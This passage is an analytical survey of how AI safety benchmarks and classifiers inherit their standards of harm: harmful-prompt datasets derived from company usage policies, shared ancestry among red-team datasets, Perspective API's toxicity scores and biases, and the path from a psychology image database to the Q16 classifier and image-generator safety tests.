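A team can also take its taxonomy from a company's terms of use. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) turned the uses prohibited by OpenAI's policy and Meta's Llama 2 policy into 11 categories and collected 30 harmful instructions for each.

Several later datasets draw on that list. *SafeInfer* (2024) introduced HarmEval, a set of about 550 questions in 11 categories, based on OpenAI's and Meta's policies as set out in the 2023 paper. CatQA, which *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) uses, has 550 questions in 11 categories with almost the same names as those in the 2023 list. The original 330 prompts are also still in use. SafeTuneBed sets aside 55 of them for training defences and draws its test items from the rest, and *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden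 in Benign Samples* (2026) uses the prompts under the name HEx-PHI.

There are fairly strong arguments for taking a benchmark's categories from a usage policy. The policy is public, somebody is responsible for it, and it is reasonable to test a company's model against the company's own rules. But a company writes a usage policy to tell customers what they may do with a product, and it considers legal and commercial risks as well as harm. The 11 categories include malware and child abuse, but also political campaigning and tailored financial advice. A company may have good reasons to stop its chatbot from giving pension advice, but a benchmark that reports a single score counts suggesting an index fund as the same kind of failure as writing a virus.

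A dataset that copies a company's policy also keeps the version that was current at the time. If OpenAI or Meta later revises its rules, a benchmark that copied them in 2023 will still test models against the old ones.

*SoSBench* (2025), a set of 3,000 hazardous science prompts, bases its categories on a summary of the risks common to the usage policies of seven developers, including DeepSeek, Qwen and xAI. GPT-4.1 sorted the prompts into these categories. Seven policies give a broader base than two, but a summary of what they have in common will tend to omit anything that only one company forbids.

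SALAD-Bench's taxonomy drew on OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies and an academic list of risks. ServiceNow later adopted that taxonomy for *AprielGuard*, so some of its guard model's harm categories originated in the two companies' policies.

### Training on one dataset and testing on its relatives

Shared sources become a practical problem when a team trains on one dataset and tests on another that overlaps with it. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) describes a method that uses a reward model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, and reports safety tests on Anthropic's red-team data, SALAD-Bench and Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 prompts that a responsible model should refuse.

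These three tests draw on overlapping data. PKU-SafeRLHF contains prompts from BeaverTails, many of which came from the Anthropic data in the first test. SALAD-Bench includes questions from both Anthropic and Do-Not-Answer, and a model trained on SafeRLHF helped to select them. The results may still be sound, because the tuned model has to write new answers and overlapping prompts don't guarantee good ones. But they are weaker evidence that the method works on unfamiliar material than results from three unrelated tests would be.

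*Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* used BeaverTails for harmful tuning and testing, and reserved PKU-SafeRLHF for a separate comparison model trained on harmful answers. The stated reason was to avoid contamination, but the two datasets share prompts, so this precaution probably separates the answers better than the questions.

### Two lines of descent

One of the two main lines of borrowing begins with Anthropic's 2022 datasets. BeaverTails uses prompts from the red-team data, and PKU-SafeRLHF shares prompts with BeaverTails. SALAD-Bench includes questions from the red-team data and more from the helpful-harmless data. Röttger and colleagues add QHarm to this line, since all its prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

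The other line begins with AdvBench and HarmBench. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of red-teaming, lists AdvBench as about 1,100 items written by people and a language model to test an attack that appends a string of text to a prompt. The count in other papers is about 500, probably because it covers only the instructions. HarmBench has 510 items, all written by people, for testing automated attacks. Both are collections of things a model should refuse, so including an item effectively labels it.

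SALAD-Bench copied questions from AdvBench, so it belongs to both lines. SORRY-Bench took categories from AdvBench and HarmBench but copied few of their prompts word for word. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), which studies chatbots that adapt to what they know about a user, in turn takes harmful queries from SORRY-Bench and other benchmarks.

Golchin and Wetter (2026) also name StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench and SG-Bench as derivatives in *Intent Laundering*. SORRY-Bench used StrongREJECT as one of its sources, so material from AdvBench or HarmBench could have reached it both directly and through StrongREJECT.

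### What a citation count can show

Golchin and Wetter report, based on Google Scholar, that more than 5,700 papers cite AdvBench, HarmBench and their main derivatives, including SORRY-Bench. That is a large number for datasets that mostly date from 2023 and 2024. The count is good evidence that researchers know these datasets, but we can infer little from it about whose standard of harm they use.

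Citation counts are hard to interpret partly because AdvBench appeared in the same paper as a well-known method for attacking language models. Li and colleagues cite that paper for its data, its attack and its way of detecting refusals, but other papers may cite it for the attack alone. It is also unclear whether a paper that cites both AdvBench and HarmBench counts once or twice in the total.

A team may reuse a dataset without its labels. *SGM* (2025), a paper on reducing toxicity in models that handle images, used BeaverTails-V, a later dataset of images and text by Ji and others. It kept only the images because the annotations didn't fit its experiment. A citation count would include this as a use of BeaverTails-V, although none of the BeaverTails-V labels appear in the new dataset. The old labels still had some influence, because *SGM* took its images from the examples rated least safe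 in each category.

Citation counts can also understate how often a dataset is used. A team that tests its model on SALAD-Bench uses hundreds of questions from AdvBench and thousands from Anthropic, but may cite neither source.

### Fragmented practice and shared ancestry

In 2024, developers mostly didn't test their models on the same safety datasets, which suggests that no small group of datasets dominated the field. Röttger and colleagues looked at the 50 best-performing entries on a popular leaderboard, which came from 29 model releases. Only 16 of the releases reported any safety figures, and 11 of those 16 relied at least partly on private data. Across all 29 releases, developers used 14 open safety datasets, six of them only once.

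The most used were TruthfulQA, in eight releases, and BBQ, in six. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods and BBQ tests for social bias, so neither belongs to the two lines described above. Anthropic's red-team data and two older toxicity datasets tied for third, with three releases each. AdvBench and HarmBench are widely cited but are not among the five most used.

General benchmark collections were just as varied. The nine that Röttger and colleagues examined drew on 26 safety datasets, 17 of which appeared in only one collection. The researchers call current practice "highly idiosyncratic" and criticize it for using only a small fraction of the available datasets. This is slightly unfair to the developers, since their models were out by July 2024 and the review includes datasets published up to December. The criticism would still hold without the later datasets, because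 the most popular ones dated from 2020 to 2022.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 38% explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, an outside regulation or a social standard. They warn that their counts come from manual coding and should be read as trends rather than exact figures. The low share suggests that the field has no common standard, since far more benchmarks would presumably have named one if it existed. The definitions and measures in the other 62% can't all have been developed independently, though, given how much teams borrow from each other.

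This is strong evidence against the idea that everybody uses the same few labels. The datasets could still share sources, because Röttger and colleagues counted them by name, and a name doesn't show where the contents came from. If three developers test their models on Anthropic's red-team data, BeaverTails and SALAD-Bench respectively, they would be counted as using three different datasets, even though all three contain questions from Anthropic's crowdworkers. A type of harm that those crowdworkers overlooked could therefore be rare in all three.

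In the same example, the datasets have common origins but different standards. The BeaverTails annotators judged their prompts afresh under their own handbook, and most of SALAD-Bench's questions came from GPT-3.5. Because the rules differ, the three developers' scores would be hard to compare, yet the developers would still run some risk of having the same blind spots. This is arguably worse for getting reliable evidence about safety than either full standardisation or full independence.

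### What guard-model developers use now

*OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the data behind a set of IBM safety tools. The sources are varied and include health advice, old Enron emails and posts from a Reddit forum on suicide. However, some of the harmful-prompt datasets overlap. The list includes AdvBench and Anthropic's data alongside SALAD-Bench, which took 5,202 of its questions from those two sources. It also includes HarmBench and StrongREJECT.

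ServiceNow tested AprielGuard in late 2025 on 11 safety datasets from at least eight different groups. These include HarmBench, ToxicChat, OpenAI's moderation test set, both versions of Aegis, the multilingual Aya Red-teaming dataset and XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. Like Bassani and Sanchez, the team compared models only on how well they told safe content from unsafe.

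The datasets contribute very uneven numbers of items, though. BeaverTails supplies 13,799 of the 44,699 items and PKU-SafeRLHF supplies 16,266, so 67% come from one research group. The *AprielGuard* paper calls PKU-SafeRLHF a "sibling project" of BeaverTails.

This matters for the overall scores, which seem to pool all the items. ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, gets an overall F1 of 0.65, close to its scores on the two Peking University datasets (0.65 and 0.56), while Meta's Llama Guard 4 gets 0.77. If each of the 11 datasets counts equally, both models average 0.74. This comparison is rough because some of the 11 scores are F1 and others measure only the share of harmful items caught. But most of Llama Guard 4's apparent lead comes from the weight of the two related Peking University datasets rather than from a general advantage.

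## Perspective API as label source, data filter and judge

A classifier's scores can spread much as a dataset's labels do. For almost ten years, researchers have often used Perspective API to measure how toxic a large body of text is. The service gives each comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and researchers have used these scores to label datasets, remove text from training data and grade finished language models. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs the service, will close it on 31 December 2026.

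### From Wikipedia comments to a standard tool

Perspective grew out of a collaboration between Jigsaw and Wikimedia on comments that Wikipedia's editors leave for each other. It launched in February 2017, according to *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020), a paper on harm in social media research. The timing helped because harassment campaigns were in the news, and Germany passed a law that year requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content, which large platforms could hardly do by hand. The New York Times and Spain's El País adopted the tool, and by 2020 its training data included comments from the Times and other news sites as well as Wikipedia. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

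Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to more capable AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw isn't offering users direct help in moving to another tool.

### Two definitions of toxicity

Jigsaw tells users that a toxic comment is a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Under this definition, a comment must be both unpleasant and likely to drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues found that Jigsaw's partly public annotation scheme let annotators label a comment toxic if it met either condition.

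Two friends arguing about football may call each other idiots without either wanting to leave. A long sales pitch may drive people out of a discussion even if it is courteous. Neither is toxic under the public definition, but an annotator following the scheme could label both toxic. Perspective is trained to reproduce annotators' labels, so a researcher who quotes the public definition describes something narrower than what the score measures. *GLaM* (2021), Google's paper on a large language model, describes the score as the probability that people would find a text "rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to make people want to leave", which is closer to the annotation scheme than to Jigsaw's definition.

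Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that toxicity reliably makes people leave. They cite a 2025 experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds made them spend less time on social media. This is a fair objection to the claim that toxicity always drives people away, but it doesn't show that toxic comments keep people in a discussion, since someone can leave an argument and keep scrolling.

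Jigsaw has not documented who the annotators were. That is a serious gap, because *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that Perspective's scores match some groups' ratings better than others'.

### How researchers have used it

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective and sorted them by what the tool was for.

| Use of Perspective | Papers | What a wrong score affects |
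|---|---|---|
| Baseline for comparing classifiers | 83 | How good a new classifier looks beside it |
| Evaluating language models | 61 | The model's reported toxicity |
| Social science on online discussion | 50 | The finding about people's behaviour |
| Filtering training data | 29 | What the model can learn |
| Critique of the tool | 18 | Nothing; the errors are the subject |

The papers that use Perspective as a baseline are weaker evidence of its quality than their number suggests, because toxicity benchmarks usually take their labels from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. A high score on such a benchmark shows that Perspective has learned the scheme well, but not that the scheme is good.

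The team searched three databases of academic papers, which gave 768 records, and could read 397 papers in full after removing duplicates and irrelevant results. The first author labelled these by hand, mostly from passages around each mention of the tool. This left 229 papers, and the team found another 12 by tracing where datasets came from. The team then checked the labels with a language model, which agreed with the first author on 97.2% of decisions about whether to include a paper, but on only 80.3% of those about its type. They reconsidered every disagreement and changed three labels. The survey's own labels thus come from a single human annotator, and the total of 241 papers is more reliable than the split between categories.

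The team acknowledges that the 12 late finds show how hard it is to list this literature completely. It also concedes that its argument about circular evaluation (explained in the next part) rests on qualitative evidence and the search, because the team did not measure how much the problem distorts results. The counts can't supply that measurement, because each paper is assigned only one category and a circular study uses Perspective in at least two ways.

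The survey understates Jigsaw's influence in one respect. The team excluded 168 of the papers it read because they didn't use Perspective, but most of these still used Jigsaw's labels, from comment datasets that Jigsaw had released for public competitions.

### One sentence through the loop

Suppose someone writes "Us queer kids ran that dance floor all night" and Perspective scores it 0.75. The sentence is harmless and the score is wrong, perhaps because "queer" often appeared as an insult in the training comments. Everyone in this example uses a threshold of 0.7.

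A company preparing text to train a language model removes everything that scores above the threshold, including this sentence. Google and DeepMind have reported filtering of this kind. Perspective will probably make the same mistake with many similar sentences, so the model will see less of how queer people write about themselves when they are enjoying life.

A second team uses the scores to label a dataset, and the sentence becomes an example of toxic text. The team then trains a language model to avoid writing text like the toxic examples, and the model learns, among other things, to avoid the word "queer".

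Finally, the team compares its model with the untrained version by having both continue a story about a school dance. The untrained model writes something close to the original sentence, which Perspective scores at 0.75 and the team counts as toxic. The trained model writes "The kids danced all night," which scores 0.03. The team reports that its method reduced toxicity, although a human reader would find nothing wrong with either continuation.

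With a threshold of 0.8, the sentence would have passed at every step. The opposite error also repeats, as when a politely worded insult that scores 0.2 stays in the training data, gets a "non-toxic" label, and passes the final test.

Mistakes at 0.75 may be common. According to Jigsaw's documentation, which Hartmann and colleagues cite, the company scales its scores on a set of comments that is half toxic. If the scaling is accurate, three in four comments with a score of 0.75 are toxic in that set. But toxic text is much rarer online, perhaps 3% at most. If the comments are otherwise similar, the odds that one with this score is toxic become

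$$\frac{0.75}{0.25} \times \frac{0.03}{0.97} \approx 0.093$$

The probability of toxicity is then about 8.5%, so roughly nine in ten such comments would be harmless. A researcher who reads 0.75 as a 75% chance of toxicity is badly wrong, even if the classifier works as designed.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), the best-known real example of the loop, used Perspective to select the test sentences, label the training text and grade the results. The researchers scored sentences from a large collection of web pages and took 25,000 from each quarter of the score range. They cut each sentence in half, gave the first half to a language model as a prompt, and counted the model's continuation as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.5. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 48% of the non-toxic prompts. After further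 training on text that Perspective had scored as non-toxic, the figure was 23%.

Gehman and colleagues kept the training text separate from the prompts, so the model could not have memorised the test. Three of them also judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs, and agreed with Perspective on 88% of the documents and 80% of the outputs. Much of the improvement is therefore probably real. But they describe checking GPT-2's output, not the retrained model's, where mistakes learned from Perspective would matter most. They also warned that filtering with Perspective could remove text by African American authors.

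The practice continues. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated a test of DExperts, a method that steers a language model while it writes. DExperts uses two additional models, an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones, and adjusts the probability of each possible next word:

$$\log P = \log P_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\log P_{\text{expert}} - \log P_{\text{anti}})$$

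plus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The researchers set α, the strength of the steering, to 1.5. If "queer" is four times as likely under the anti-expert as under the expert, its weight falls by a factor of $4^{1.5}$, or eight.

Both sets of comments used to train DExperts came from a Jigsaw dataset, and Perspective scored the output. People labelled the comments, so the training data and the judge are linked through Jigsaw's annotators and not directly through Perspective's scores. About 4.2% of GPT-2's continuations scored above 0.5 without steering, and none did with it. On prompts designed to draw out hateful stereotypes without slurs, 98.5% of the steered continuations counted as safe. Surana and colleagues treat that result as a weakness of DExperts, but some of the continuations counted as safe may also be hateful, because Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective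 systematically misses this kind of hate speech.

### The same text, scored again

Jigsaw retrained Perspective over the years without letting users choose a version, and announced only some of the changes. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring the RealToxicityPrompts data with Perspective in February 2023. About 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had moved the other way. The paper reports a 49% net fall in toxic prompts, but its counts (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give 46%.

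Many of the changes were corrections. The score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, the score for a question about internet-connected products fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the score for Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The new version also detected obscene compound words that the old one had missed. Jigsaw was right to fix these errors, but scores from different years were no longer comparable as a result.

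Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that was then about six months old. Results on its main toxicity measure changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th least toxic to 23rd. The least toxic models hardly moved, and the most recent additions didn't change, presumably because HELM had scored them with the current version.

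The drift also made new methods look better than they were. In a summary of the work, Pozzobon (2023) notes that GPT-3's average worst-case toxicity on toxic prompts fell from 0.75 to 0.62 when the team rescored the same text. A researcher who compared the new score with the published one would have reported a reduction of 0.13 for a method that did nothing. Rescoring the old text along with the new avoids this error, but nobody will be able to do that after 31 December.

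### German, Hindi and African-American English

Perspective's errors also differ by language and dialect. The evidence is strongest for German. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to score German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and their English translations. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. In a sample of 10,000 tweets, a platform using the recommended threshold of 0.7 would have removed about ten times as many in German as in translation. Across all thresholds, it would typically have removed more than four times as many.

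A machine translator may soften insults, making the English look milder than it should. Nogara and colleagues therefore translated Italian tweets into both German and English, and got similar results. They also found that the ten most common scores accounted for more than 10% of the results for German tweets, whereas scores in other languages were spread smoothly. German summaries of Wikipedia articles showed the same pattern. A fault in the model explains these results much better than rudeness among German speakers does.

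In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) took a short English sentence that opens with a strong obscenity and replaced that word with a Hindi equivalent in Latin letters. Perspective scored the English version 0.97 and the version with the Hindi word 0.10, a large difference, but one based on a single pair of sentences. It also scored "You are a Tamilian!" 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" 0.17.

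The same paper has broader evidence from 73 million tweets in seven countries. The researchers put words that were common in high-scoring tweets into template sentences to see how the score changed. In India, words such as "muslim" and "feminist" raised the score, although local annotators found these words, as a group, no more offensive than a group that had little effect on the score. Annotators in Nigeria did find the comparable group more offensive, so some scores that look biased to outsiders may match local opinion.

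*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem for African-American English with two pairs of phrases. In one pair, Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, though speakers of the dialect understand the first as non-toxic. The paper's best-known result, that tweets in the dialect are about twice as likely to be labelled offensive or abusive, comes from classifiers the researchers trained themselves, but the appendix reports similar bias in Perspective.

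Outsiders can measure these gaps, but they can't determine the cause unless Jigsaw publishes its annotation records. Annotators may have misread the dialect, followed instructions that ignored it, or seen too little of it, and each problem would need a different remedy.

### The case for Perspective

Researchers had good reasons to use Perspective. It was free, usually returned a score in a tenth of a second, and covered 18 languages. Gehman and colleagues scored at least 80 gigabytes of text, more than any team of annotators could have read. Automatic scoring also spares people from reading abusive text all day.

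Jigsaw was also more open than most companies. It published model documentation, advice on thresholds and some of its training data. It reported that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man", and ran a public competition to fix the problem. Hartmann and colleagues admit that they could list so many of Perspective's failures partly because Jigsaw let people examine it, and closed competitors may well be worse.

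Perspective's accuracy looks better in comparison with rivals than in absolute terms. On a representative sample of one day's tweets, it detected hate speech very poorly but still did better than academic models. For *Why So Toxic?* (2022), a study of chatbots, three of the authors labelled messages and compared their majority answer with Perspective's. Only 53% of the messages it flagged were toxic by their judgment, and it missed 36% of the toxic ones. They considered this accurate enough for their study. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) still called Perspective the state of the art, while listing complaints about its reliance on swear words.

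The best argument for a common tool is that it makes studies comparable. A biased classifier can still show which of two models is more toxic, provided the bias stays the same over time and affects both models equally. Retraining Perspective broke the first condition, and filtering with Perspective breaks the second, because a filtered model avoids the text that Perspective misjudges. The argument holds best when a researcher scores all the models on the same day and none of them has learned from Perspective.

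### What replaces it

Unitary's Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative. Anyone can download it and keep the same version indefinitely, which solves the problem of silent retraining. But Unitary trained it on the datasets from three Jigsaw competitions, so it keeps Jigsaw's concept of toxicity. It covers only seven languages, and Unitary warns in the documentation that the model counts profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.

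Perspective and Detoxify often give the same answer. In *Why So Toxic?*, Perspective agreed with ToxicBert, an early Unitary model, on 96.1% of decisions, and with a third classifier on 78.9%. These are raw percentages, but we would expect such a gap if Perspective and ToxicBert learned from related labels. Replacing Perspective with Detoxify as the judge of a Perspective-filtered model would therefore do little to make the judge independent of the filter.

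The dialect problem has carried over too. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran ToxicBert on 10,000 tweets in African-American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The African-American English tweets had an average toxicity score of 0.279, compared with 0.148 for the others, and their average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times higher. Ghimire relied on a model's dialect labels and assumed that all the tweets were harmless, so some of the difference may come from the tweets' content rather than their dialect. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) controlled for grammar and meaning when comparing six tools, including Perspective and Detoxify, and still found bias in most of them.

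Replacing Perspective API with OpenAI's moderation service would again make researchers dependent on one company's service. The OpenAI service is free and has a fixed list of 13 categories, and the company can change the underlying model without changing its name. Guard models that take a written policy let users supply their own definition of harm, but researchers then need to publish both the policy and the exact model version.

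Before the closure, Hartmann and colleagues scored 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, and released the results. The archive will let researchers compare a new classifier with Perspective as it stood in the summer of 2026. The scores would also be convenient training data for a replacement, which would repeat Perspective's mistakes about German and African-American English. Hartmann and colleagues want people to use the scores only for historical comparison, and recommend human labels for new evaluations where possible. They have also asked Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines before it shuts down the service.

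## From a psychology image set to a test for unsafe images

Q16 is one of the classifiers that researchers most often use to check generated images for violence, hate and similar content. Unlike Perspective's annotators, the people who produced Q16's labels are well documented. They were American online workers and Australian psychology students who rated photographs for use in experiments on moral judgment, and they were not asked whether a picture was unsafe.

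### The photographs and the people who rated them

Psychologists who study moral judgment usually give people short texts to read. Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018) wanted an alternative, because people take in a picture within seconds and react differently to a picture of an assault than to the word "assault". They assembled *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*, a set of 2,941 photographs that other researchers could use freely.

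To keep their own preferences out of the collection, the researchers had 476 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, find most of the pictures. About 90% of these workers were in the United States and 10% in India, and about 90% had at least started university. Each searched Wikimedia Commons and Flickr for 20 pictures that represented two assigned moral concepts. The concepts included "Cruelty" and "Theft", but also "Politeness", "Tradition" and "Reminders that humans are animals too". When the workers kept submitting the same pictures, the researchers added 362 more. They then removed pictures with restrictive licences, and another group of workers screened out famous people, prominent text, logos and anything that wasn't a photograph, such as cartoons.

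A separate group of 2,716 annotators rated the photographs. They were 1,812 online workers in the United States and 904 undergraduates from the University of Melbourne's psychology participant pool. The students were 19 on average, and 24% were men. For the moral rating, annotators completed the sentence "This image portrays something …" on a scale from 1 ("immoral/blameworthy") to 5 ("moral/praiseworthy"). On seven other scales, they rated how pleasant and how exciting each picture was, and how much it made them think of each of five moral values, such as fairness or loyalty. They did not rate whether a picture was safe or whether anyone should be allowed to see it.

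Each picture received about 35 ratings on each scale. The team made sure that at least five came from American liberals, five from conservatives, five from moderates or others, and five from Australian students. The text safety datasets of 2023 and 2024 report no comparable effort to balance their annotators' politics.

The intraclass correlation for a single annotator's moral rating was between 0.40 and 0.60, which is "fair" by a common rule of thumb. For the average of all the ratings it was at least 0.75, or "excellent", so a second group of similar people would probably produce similar averages. But individuals often disagreed, and Crone and colleagues note that much of the variation in ratings came from something other than the picture. They expected gender, religion and vegetarianism to make a difference. A group with more vegetarians, for example, would presumably give a photograph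 of a sheep's slaughter a lower average rating. Crone and colleagues also warn that the photographs themselves may reflect a Western point of view.

### How Q16 uses the ratings

By 2022, researchers had begun to publish datasheets, which are standard questionnaires about what a dataset contains. Question 16 asks whether the dataset includes anything that, viewed directly, "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". Nobody can check a million images by hand, so in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) built a classifier to find likely cases and named it after the question.

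The training labels came from SMID's average moral ratings. The 962 pictures with an average below 2.5 became examples of inappropriate content, and the 712 with an average above 3.5 became counterexamples. The other 1,267 were left out. Crone and colleagues had used the same cut-offs to colour their graphs and count "morally good" and "morally bad" pictures.

Most of the averages are accurate only to within about half a point. A picture with an average of 2.4 may not really differ from one with 2.6, yet the first became an example of inappropriate content and the second was left out. The cut-offs also removed some of the pictures annotators disagreed about most. If half the annotators rated a picture 1 and the other half rated it 4, its average is 2.5, so Q16 was not trained on it.

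Q16 relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them online. CLIP converts an image or a sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and its training gives matching images and sentences similar embeddings. Schramowski and colleagues first compared each SMID picture with two sentences, "This image is about something positive" and "This image is about something negative". They also tried "moral" and "immoral", and "praiseworthy" and "blameworthy", but "positive" and "negative" separated the pictures best. They then used training to adjust the two text embeddings directly, without changing CLIP itself. The resulting embeddings need not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

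Q16 measures how close an image embedding $x$ is to a text embedding $z$ by their cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(x,z) = \frac{x \cdot z}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose an image has the embedding (3, 4), the "inappropriate" text embedding is (0, 1), and the one for counterexamples is (−1, 0). The similarities are then 4/5 = 0.8 and −3/5 = −0.6. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities, and the probability that the image is inappropriate is

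$$\frac{e^{0.8}}{e^{0.8} + e^{-0.6}} \approx 0.80$$

If SMID's annotators had given this picture an average above 3.5, the training procedure would move the two text embeddings until the probability fell.

The best version of Q16 classified 96.3% of SMID pictures correctly when tested on pictures it had not trained on. Labeling every picture inappropriate would have been correct 57% of the time. The test included only pictures with clearly high or low average ratings, but a classifier in use also has to handle those in between.

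Sixty training pictures were enough for an accuracy above 90%. With about 35 ratings each, they represent roughly 2,100 moral judgments. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that CLIP had already learned a notion of inappropriate content from the web and needed only a little steering. That seems right. The annotators' ratings determined which pictures served as examples of good and bad, but CLIP largely determines how Q16 extends the distinction to pictures unlike those in SMID. The people who wrote the text beside 400 million web images therefore had a large, undocumented influence on Q16's standard. Retraining Q16 on ratings from another country would show how much the annotators matter by comparison.

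### What Q16 flagged in ImageNet

Schramowski and colleagues then ran Q16 on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. For this, they lowered the cut-off for inappropriate examples from 2.5 to 1.5, so only the most strongly condemned SMID pictures counted as inappropriate. The 96.3% accuracy therefore doesn't strictly apply to this version of Q16.

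Q16 flagged 40,501 images, or about 3%. The most common objects were gas masks (797 images), guillotines (783) and revolvers (725). The flagged images also included 554 of ticks and 397 of spiders, along with burning buildings, caged animals and an injured penguin.

A tick has done nothing blameworthy and a gas mask protects its wearer, so Q16 seems to respond partly to whatever people find frightening or unpleasant. That would also explain why "negative" worked better than "immoral" in the ready-made sentences. This isn't necessarily a fault in a tool for answering Question 16, because pictures of spiders do make some people anxious. But it shows that Q16 had already moved away from the question SMID's annotators answered.

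Q16 also found serious cases that people had missed. In ImageNet, it flagged misogynistic images that an earlier manual survey had overlooked. In OpenImages, another large collection, it flagged a picture of American soldiers posing with dead bodies at Abu Ghraib prison. Human annotators had already worked on that picture, and its labels were "person", "man", "clothing" and "human face". This is a good reason to use such a classifier, provided that somebody then reviews what it flags.

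Schramowski and colleagues warn that Q16 "may primarily mirror the moral compass and social expectations" of SMID's 2,716 annotators. They recommend that a dataset's creators inspect and describe the flagged images rather than remove them. They also expect that the data will need updating as ideas of what is offensive change.

### From documenting datasets to testing image generators

The first major reuse followed this advice. *LAION-5B* (2022) presented a dataset of more than five billion image links with captions and used Q16 to tag potentially inappropriate content. The tagged images often showed pornography, weapons or violence, but some showed Halloween costumes, comics or games. LAION left the tagged images in the dataset and let users decide what to filter.

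The developers of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator released in 2022, trained it on LAION-5B data without excluding the tagged images. LAION later removed 2,236 links after people found that some led to suspected child sexual abuse material. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes how LAION matched links and images against lists of known illegal material, with help from child protection organisations. LAION based this decision on the law and didn't need a general model of what people find inappropriate.

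*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) made Q16 a tool for grading image generators. Two of the four researchers had also built Q16, and Schramowski was by then affiliated with LAION. The paper introduced I2P (short for "inappropriate image prompts"), a set of 4,703 prompts that users had written for image generators. Each prompt comes with scores from three detectors, including Q16, for how often Stable Diffusion's pictures were inappropriate. Some of the prompts look harmless, so I2P is useful for testing what a generator produces when nobody has asked for anything shocking.

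The same paper offers a remedy. An image generator starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step, according to its prediction of what the noise is. Let $\epsilon_0$ be the prediction without a prompt and $\epsilon_p$ the prediction with the user's prompt. Safe Latent Diffusion replaces the usual combination of the two with

$$\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon_0 + s\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_0 - \gamma)$$

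where $s$ sets how closely the picture follows the prompt. The correction $\gamma$ comes from a third prediction, made from a list of unwanted concepts. It applies only where the prompt is pulling the picture towards those concepts, and it pushes the picture away from them.

The team says that policies such as the one for DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, inspired its default list of 20 terms. The list includes "child abuse" and "brutality", but also "nudity", "bodily fluids" and "blood". A user who asked for a picture of a sheep being slaughtered would probably get one with less blood. The team acknowledges that an artist and a four-year-old need different settings, and provides four levels of strength.

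The filter and the classifier that tests it are not fully independent here, because Stable Diffusion encodes prompts with a CLIP text encoder and Q16 is also built on CLIP. If CLIP fails to associate some kind of picture with harm, Safe Latent Diffusion may not remove it and Q16 may not flag it. The problem is milder than when Perspective is used for both filtering and grading, because Safe Latent Diffusion doesn't train on Q16's outputs.

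I2P and Q16 are now standard in research on concept erasure, which aims to stop image generators from depicting particular things. *When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) follows *Safe Latent Diffusion* in grading pictures with Q16 and NudeNet, a nudity detector, and counts a picture as harmful if either one flags it. The harmful rate on I2P is 42.2% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 12.7% with Safe Latent Diffusion and 10.2% with the paper's improved version of it. The fall from 42.2% is too large to be explained by classifier error. The 2.5-point gap between the two methods is less certain, because they may leave behind different kinds of borderline pictures and Q16 may flag one kind more readily.

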